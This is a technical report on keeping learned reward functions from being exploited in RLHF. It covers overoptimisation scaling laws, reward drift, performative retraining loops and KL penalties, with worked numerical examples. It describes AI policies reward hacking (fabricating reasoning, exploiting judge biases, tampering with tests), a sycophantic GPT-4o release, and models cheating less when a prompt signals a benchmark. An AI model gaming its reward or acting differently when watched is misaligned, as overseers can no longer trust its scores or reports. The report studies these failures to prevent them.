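# Keeping a reward function that learns from becoming exploitable

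## Reward functions, reward models and how they drift

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output, such as a chatbot's replies or a chess program's moves. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. A programmer can write one for chess in a single line that gives a point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody can write a comparable rule for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Developers of language models therefore usually fit a reward function to data, and one learned this way is called a reward model.

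The score used in training, whether written or learned, is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which would express what people actually wanted. Training reinforces a high score whether or not the output deserved it, so a policy that keeps improving tends eventually to reach outputs that the proxy scores wrongly. Researchers call this reward hacking. The natural response is to correct the reward function as its flaws appear, but a reward function that keeps changing can also drift until almost any output earns a high score and the score no longer tracks anything people wanted. Researchers have proposed limits that could hold this drift in check, and each needs a person or model competent to set and enforce it.

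### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made reward models practical for deep neural networks. They ran three processes in parallel. A policy acted in a video game or a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network fitted a reward function to all the choices so far, and the policy trained on that reward function. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no predefined reward function.

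Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their three-step method is what people usually mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model was trained to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy until its outputs scored well with the reward model. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

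The second step needs a bridge from choices to scores. Both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the reward. If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), so people should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of three points raises that to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting R until its predictions match the choices people made. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives a loss of 1.31, so a vote for B moves the two scores together more than a vote for A moves them apart. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

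The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A more serious limitation is that comparisons are informative only about outputs similar to the ones people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate for all others.

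The standard measure of how far a policy has moved into that unknown territory is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, and averages it over the new policy's outputs. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and training moves it to (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Unlike an everyday distance, the divergence depends on direction, and the move back from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.51 nats. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows without limit as the policy concentrates on outputs that its earlier version almost never produced.

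Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each output. The penalty was proportional to the log ratio between the current policy and the reference policy, which was the policy from the first step. Their stated reason was to reduce overoptimisation.

### Overoptimisation and distribution shift

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means a higher true reward. It is hard to measure with human judges because tracking the true reward throughout training takes a very large number of judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were defined as the true reward. The study used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,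 on those labels. It then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure their true reward.

The proxy score went on rising and the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α reflects how fast training pays off at first and β how strongly the flaws of the proxy bite later. A little calculus locates the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the point where the whole gain has vanished at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so held up for longer. Larger policies, rather surprisingly, did not overoptimise sooner: the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Only two policy sizes went into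 that comparison, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once policies become capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

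Earlier work left open how much training a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concluded that the achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results fitted the predicted dependence on M well. Because that dependence is logarithmic, collecting more data is an inefficient way to make further training safe. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so by the formula alone, 500 times the data supports about twice the divergence and about 40% more gain. These experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy and used no human judges,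 so the figures may not carry over to full training runs.

The curve bends downward mainly because of distribution shift. The reward model is trained on one population of outputs and then scores another. In the InstructGPT project, most of the comparisons covered outputs from earlier, imitation-trained policies, and only some covered outputs from the policies that reinforcement learning was producing. Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect with length. If longer answers were always better among the old outputs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. Training then makes answers longer than any in the comparison data, and the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even though they are no longer better. The team had seen this in other experiments, in which policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

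### Two failures

A frozen reward function fails because it doesn't change as the policy does. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what mattered in Pong, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which produced endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training guarded against this kind of exploitation, and the researchers concluded that human feedback has to be interwoven with learning.

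*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so it is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists.

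Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a mild geometric condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds as a correction. The definition is also very strict, since one misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to reach that pair. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward, and counts that proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

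A constant reward function gives every output the same score, so no policy can raise its score at the expense of the true reward, and the function passes the test of Skalse and colleagues. It is also useless for training, because it provides no signal about which outputs are better. Someone who keeps repairing a reward function by removing whatever the policy has been exploiting could in principle end up with a constant one, even if each repair is reasonable.

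Reward functions that change can drift. In the extreme case, updates make the reward trivially satisfiable, so that behaviour that does little or none of the intended work earns close to the maximum. The usual candidates for such behaviour are padding an answer and endorsing the user's opinion, since neither takes skill. A model that supplies its own reward may even settle on one constant answer. Drift and exploitation of a frozen reward function can look alike from outside, with high scores and poor outputs in both. However, their remedies conflict, because exploitation is a reason to update more often, while drift is a reason to update less often or under tighter rules.

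In April 2025, drift affected a public release of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the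 same kind of user approval that the new signal rewarded.

### Reward hacking in current models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) traces reward hacking in today's systems to a single weakness, which is that the score compresses a many-sided goal into one number. This is true whether the score comes from human preferences, an AI judge or an automatic checker such as a suite of software tests. Very different behaviours end up with the same score, so a fabricated argument may score as well as a valid proof. The simplest exploits target surface features such as length and agreement. More capable policies fabricate reasoning, exploit the judge's biases or tamper with the tests themselves.

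Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation but has not stopped it, and each round helps less. Wang and colleagues argue that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often stabilise their shared blind spots. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with adding an automated monitor that cuts the reward whenever it detects cheating. Training then reinforces any cheating the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may catch little later on.

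The latest cheating rates are lower but hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) also found less cheating on a benchmark of tasks with a tempting shortcut built in. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls the work tentative. If the effect is general, some of the improvement reflects models recognising a test, and measured cheating rates understate how often models cheat elsewhere.

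### Where a limit can go

Methods for keeping an updated reward function from becoming exploitable go by many names in the literature. This report calls them all "bounded modifiers", though researchers do not group them under that term. A bounded modifier is a learned change to a reward function, with the size, speed or source of the change limited by a rule that the policy cannot alter. Limits on the policy itself serve a related purpose. R₀ is the original reward function and Rₜ is the version after t updates. There are five places to put a limit.

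- On the policy. A KL penalty keeps its outputs near those that the reward model learned from. It leaves the reward function alone, and it measures how much the policy has changed but not in which direction: as Wang and colleagues point out, a shift to a sycophantic tone costs very little divergence.
- On the size of a correction. The rule might be that Rₜ and R₀ never differ by more than c on any output. Two outputs that R₀ placed more than 2c apart then keep their order whatever the updates do. By the same arithmetic, an error larger than 2c in R₀ is beyond repair.
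- On the speed of an update. Here Rₜ₊₁ may differ from Rₜ by only a small amount. This does not cap the total, since fifty steps of 0.1 in the same direction add up to five points, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference. It does give an overseer time to notice.
- On the source of the data. Some comparisons can come from people or checks outside the training loop, or from a fixed set that no update replaces, so that the reward function keeps an anchor while the rest of it changes.
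- On the policy's influence. When a policy's outputs become the material for the next round of comparisons, the policy partly determines its own future reward. A rule can restrict which outputs enter the data, or remove any benefit to the policy from changing what the reward function learns.

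## What updating a reward can gain, and when repeated updates settle

A person who revises a reward function during training can in theory turn a harmful reward into a useful one, if the revisions come soon enough. This result assumes the person's knowledge of what matters doesn't depend on the policy. In RLHF it does, because each new reward model learns from outputs that the previous one encouraged. Repeated updates can therefore settle, oscillate or diverge.

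### Why a fixed, incomplete reward fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J < L of them in the proxy reward. Raising any attribute increases both the person's utility U and the use of scarce resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI system can change the world along any feasible path that eventually raises the proxy reward as high as possible. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only ad revenue and engagement.

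If the world settles under this optimisation, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor (their Theorem 1). If diversity were still above its floor, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on ad revenue, so the world would not have settled. This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is disastrous. For any level of utility u, call a feasible state acceptable if its utility is at least u. Suppose that for every u the set of acceptable states is compact (closed and bounded), so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with each of its attributes will eventually push utility below u, however low u is, if the minimum value of some omitted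 attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set is compact. From there the robot can still lower the omitted attribute and raise the proxy. Full optimisation therefore ends in states that score higher than any acceptable one, so their utility is below u. Conversely, where compactness fails, some incomplete proxy allows utility to keep returning to an acceptable level.

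Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The theorem applies if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and two further technical conditions hold.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derived a lower bound on the information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed reward function safe for a very capable agent. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before the agent can be expected to reach one of them. For a coding agent, they suggest that identifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer must list millions or billions of outcomes. They assume that knowing the value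 of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of another, so the bound overstates the difficulty wherever preferences generalise. They expect continual updating to reduce the information needed, because the designer can respond to what the agent does, but they leave open when updating is enough.

### An update in time and an update too late

The recommender example shows how much timing matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set utility to the sum of the four attributes and cap the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 each for ad revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below 0. The robot uses up spare resources first, then lowers diversity and well-being equally to raise ad revenue and engagement equally. Each day, it moves one unit of distance in the four-dimensional space of attributes.

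| Day | Ad revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 12.6 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Stopping the robot on day 4.7 keeps a utility of 20, the highest that the resource limit allows. A designer who checks weekly finds 19.5. One who checks fortnightly finds 14.1 and would have done better never to start the robot. The damage accelerates because the robot's trades get worse. At the end, it gives up one point each of diversity and well-being to gain 0.07 each of ad revenue and engagement. Utility stops falling at 14.1 only because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2's losses are unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources.

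A late update can still help. If the designers switch the proxy to diversity and well-being on day 11.2, the robot moves resources back and utility climbs to 20 again. This works because the robot can undo every trade in the model. If a damaged community doesn't recover, a late update only keeps utility from falling further.

None of this is guaranteed for an arbitrary robot. In the worst case, such a robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so makes a gain in the proxy possible. They also assume that utility is smooth and concave, and that resource use is smooth and convex.

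Under these assumptions, the person should reward the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities, using as the proxy the true utility function with the omitted attributes held at their current values. By Theorem 3, the current state then has a neighbourhood in which every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The guarantee holds under repeated updates as long as the robot cannot leave the neighbourhood between them. If the robot moves slower than ε and the person updates the proxy every δ units of time, the neighbourhood must contain a ball of radius εδ around the current state. This condition limits the robot's speed, whereas the trust-region methods discussed later limit how fast the reward is updated.

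In the recommender, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 1/4 for ad revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two attributes, so the designers' proxy is the right one. It stops being right after day 4.7, even though the designers' values haven't changed.

The guarantee can also stop applying before the best state is reached. With levels of 4, 4, 4 and 7.2, utility is 19.2, but three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so there is no strict top two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the optimum only by also assuming that the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed. The person then rewards the most and least sensitive attributes at each step. From the original start, four such updates raise utility from 16 to 19.0, 19.9, 19.95 and finally 20.

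The weak point is that the person must observe the whole state and understand their own utility well enough to rank every attribute, even those that are hard to measure, by how much a small change in it would currently affect that utility. They must also remain able to change the proxy. In RLHF, much of the required knowledge would have to come from the reward model itself.

### When retraining settles

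Developers retrain reward models to counter distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this shift can do harm even with unlimited data from earlier policies. But retraining changes the policy again, which changes the next round of data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed loops of this kind. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Their main theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

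ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far its distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

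A one-line case shows both outcomes. Suppose a reward model estimates how much raters like a confident tone. Their underlying liking is 1, but the policy writes more confidently when the estimate is high, and this exposure adds e times the current estimate to their next judgments:

next estimate = 1 + e × current estimate

With squared error as the loss, γ/β equals 1, so the theorem requires e to be below 1. If the estimate starts at 0 and e = 0.5, repeated updates give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If e = 1.2, the estimates are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit.

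Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the framework so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

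Stronger regularisation can restore convergence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds a penalty on large predictions, which in the one-line case divides the right-hand side of the update rule by 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 1, each new estimate is 0.5 plus 0.6 times the current one, and the estimates settle at 1.25.

Keeping old data helps in some cases. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. In the one-line case with e = −1.2, ordinary retraining overshoots and the estimates swing ever more widely, but they settle near 0.45 if the last two rounds are pooled equally. Pooling doesn't help in the self-reinforcing case of e = 1.2, because every earlier round pushes the estimates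 in the same direction.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the theory to policies that alter their own rewards and environment. They proved that repeated policy optimisation converges if a penalty on concentrated behaviour is heavy enough relative to the sensitivity of the environment. Their sufficient condition is very demanding. With a single state, a discount factor of 0.9 and an environment where only the reward responds to the policy, it requires a penalty weight more than 240,000 times the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.01, the weight would be 2,400, and a policy choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by a full point would take the better one 50.002% of the time. Lighter penalties may work in practice, but the calculation shows that an easy way to make a loop settle is to make the policy almost ignore the reward.

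### A stable reward can be wrong

In the one-line case with e = 0.5, retraining settles at 2 although the raters' underlying liking is 1. Hardt argues that this kind of error is often tolerable, because retraining recovers the direction of the underlying signal even when it gets the size wrong. If feedback inflates every score by the same factor, the ranking of outputs stays the same.

The scores can rank outputs wrongly when feedback is stronger for some outputs than for others, and Hardt's formulas also cover this case. Suppose honest replies have an underlying value of 1 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while flattering replies have a value of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.8. The scores settle at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 for honesty and 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 for flattery. Both scores are stable, but the reward model now ranks flattery above honesty.

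A system can be stable because it receives no new information. In Hardt's model of language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text, if 10% of each round's data is fresh and real, the language model's error shrinks by a tenth per round, and about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. With no fresh data, the language model stays exactly as it started, however bad that was. If a policy has collapsed to one reply, every new comparison sets that reply against itself and cannot change its score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in practice retraining stops once the updates fall below a threshold, a test that a collapsed system would pass.

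Perdomo and colleagues contrast stable models with performatively optimal ones, which have the lowest possible loss on the data they produce. Under their assumptions the two are close, at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But the optimal model isn't necessarily correct either. In another of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias grows with the model's confidence. The optimal model is more confident than the stable one, because confidence makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

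For policies, Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, a pays 0.5 − 0.2θ and b pays 0.5 + 0.2θ. (The 0.2 can be any positive number below 0.25.) Always taking b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Taking b only three-quarters of the time raises its payoff and earns 0.525 on average, but retraining moves the policy away from this mix because always taking b then looks better.

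*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier retraining methods all aimed at stable policies, and proposes a method that converges to the optimal policy. This is an improvement when the reward measures something real, such as a recommender's effect on its users, but a hazard when the reward function is learned from the policy's outputs. The optimal policy may then be one that makes its own reward easier to earn. Such a learning process is called riggable, and there are specific remedies for it.

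### Whether RLHF meets the condition

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, applied the convergence theorem to repeated rounds of RLHF. A performatively stable reward model would still fit the outputs of a policy trained against it, so by their account the policy would not have overoptimised it. But they conclude that the theorem's sensitivity condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the best policy. Without that condition, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, although the loop may still converge. In their experiments, overoptimisation tended to shrink over four rounds but did not disappear.

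*The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes a similar argument about single rounds. It predicts that optimising a misspecified reward can make the policy jump discontinuously to a different style of behaviour. It interprets an earlier finding, that RLHF taught models to exploit evaluators' biases, as one such jump, but does not test the prediction directly.

The size of the jump depends on the weight of the KL penalty, w. Suppose the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability, and let g be the first output's reward minus the second's. The optimal policy chooses the first output with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g/w)). With w = 1, moving g from −0.1 to 0.1 raises that probability from 47.5% to 52.5%. With w = 0.01, the same change in g raises it from 0.005% to 99.995%. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, at which moving g from −0.001 to 0.001 would have the same effect if training reached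 the optimum.

The penalty reliably stabilizes the loop only while the reference policy is fixed. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, in a setting where each round's policy can supply both the next round's outputs and its reference policy. They proved that some combinations of settings guarantee stability. But with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy data, the policy can oscillate when preferences are cyclic (people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), and can collapse onto a few responses when preferences follow a consistent order. They found similar behaviour when they analysed Direct Preference Optimization, a related and widely used method.

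Under their formula, collapse can happen quickly. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 60% of the time, the penalty weight is 0.1 and the policy initially chooses that response 50% of the time. With a fixed reference policy, that rate rises to 73% and stays there in later rounds. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the rate rises to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% over five rounds.

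## Limits on how far the policy may move

The most common limit is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference policy without changing the reward function. With a fixed reference, the penalty limits the policy's total movement, but if developers keep resetting the reference to the latest policy, it limits only each step.

### The penalised objective

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

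J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty (w in the previous section). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory, from which researchers brought it to language models in 2019. Substituting the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

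J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), with π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. In the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". Every β points of extra reward multiply an output's relative probability by e, or about 2.7.

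Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a thousand outputs, and the exploit scores 10 while every ordinary answer scores 1. Training multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(9/β). At β = 1 the factor is about 8,100, and the exploit makes up 89% of outputs. At β = 2 the factor is 90, and the exploit makes up 8%. Keeping it below 1% takes a β of about 3.9, but such a heavy penalty also limits wanted improvements. If two ordinary answers start out equally likely and one deserves a point more, the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and only 56% at β = 3.9.

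The optimum depends only on the reference policy and the current reward function, so if the reference is fixed, mistakes in earlier reward functions don't affect it. If an update corrects the exploit's score, training to the new optimum removes the exploit. If updates drift until every output earns the same reward, the optimum is the reference policy, so the policy loses what it has learned but becomes no worse than the reference. The penalty protects less well against updates that increase the scale of the rewards. Doubling the gap between the exploit's reward and that of ordinary answers from 9 to 18 has the same effect as halving β, and at β = 2 it raises the exploit's probability from 8% to 89%. A fixed β therefore limits how far the policy moves only if something else limits the range of rewards.

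The penalty also does little to limit easy behaviour that is already common in the reference policy. Always producing a behaviour with reference probability p requires a KL divergence of −log p nats. If a fifth of the reference policy's replies flatter the user, flattering every user requires 1.6 nats, while using the rare exploit every time requires 6.9. An update that rewards flattery can therefore make the policy flatter every user within a KL budget that would stop the exploit. A tight budget may even increase the policy's reliance on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on length.

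### What the penalty achieves in practice

Besides the curve for reinforcement learning described earlier, Gao and colleagues fitted one in 2022 for best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

R(d) = d (a − b d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even n = 1,000 gives only 5.9 nats. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same change in reward, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit another.

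In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the weight of the explicit penalty changed how far the policy moved but not its gold score at any given distance, so the penalty did little more than stopping training early would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their training algorithm also discouraged large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. This idea comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and can also be used to limit reward updates.

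Later experiments give conflicting results on how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter AI judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with a small AI judge. The model's accuracy started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. Such outputs are very unlikely under the reference policy,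 which may be why the penalty worked so well here.

When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge with an automatic check of the answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 73% with or without the penalty. A smaller model reached 44% with the penalty and 52% without it. Results like these help explain why some developers now omit the penalty when the reward comes from a rule. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports two other arguments for omitting it, that the policy can explore more widely and that training needs less memory. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward.

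Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the distance penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely change the reward, and away from exploits, which they argue tend to be sharp peaks in the reward. On the mathematics task with the AI judge, the method raised accuracy to 67.8%. But it is poorly suited to catching drift. The researchers acknowledge that it could favour regions that are flat but wrong, and a reward function that is trivially easy to satisfy is flat almost everywhere.

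Developers who keep a KL budget can use the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues to set it, adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. This rule applies to the exact divergence, but *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that developers estimate the divergence from sampled outputs and clip it, which introduces error. A rare exploit may not appear in the sample.

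Gao and colleagues also worked out what a changing reward would do to their curve. They assumed that training a fresh reward model in each of k rounds leaves a and b unchanged, and that the distances d covered in each round add up. Under those assumptions, the gold score for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d (a − b log(d/k))

Its peak is then k times as far away and k times as high as with a single reward model, a much larger gain than any penalty weight produced. This result depends on every new reward model being as hard to exploit as the first. If the updates drift, b rises from round to round and the extra distance can do harm.

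### Rewards with heavy tails

Average reward can change greatly even when the KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward function sometimes makes enormous errors. The proof assumes that the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any such distribution, any target average and any positive limit on divergence, another distribution exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

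The proof works by moving a tiny amount of probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose a heavy-tailed reward exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), and a light-tailed one exceeds t with probability exp(−t). In each case, raising the probability of a score above t to 5/t adds about five points to the average reward.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Order-2 Rényi cost, heavy tail |
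|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.97 nats | 0.13 nats | 21 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 5.00 nats | 0.005 nats | 976 nats |

With the light tail, a five-point gain requires about five nats of divergence at either threshold. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because the policy has to produce extreme outputs less and less often. For the heavy tail, the constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. If the extreme scores are errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays no higher than the reference policy's.

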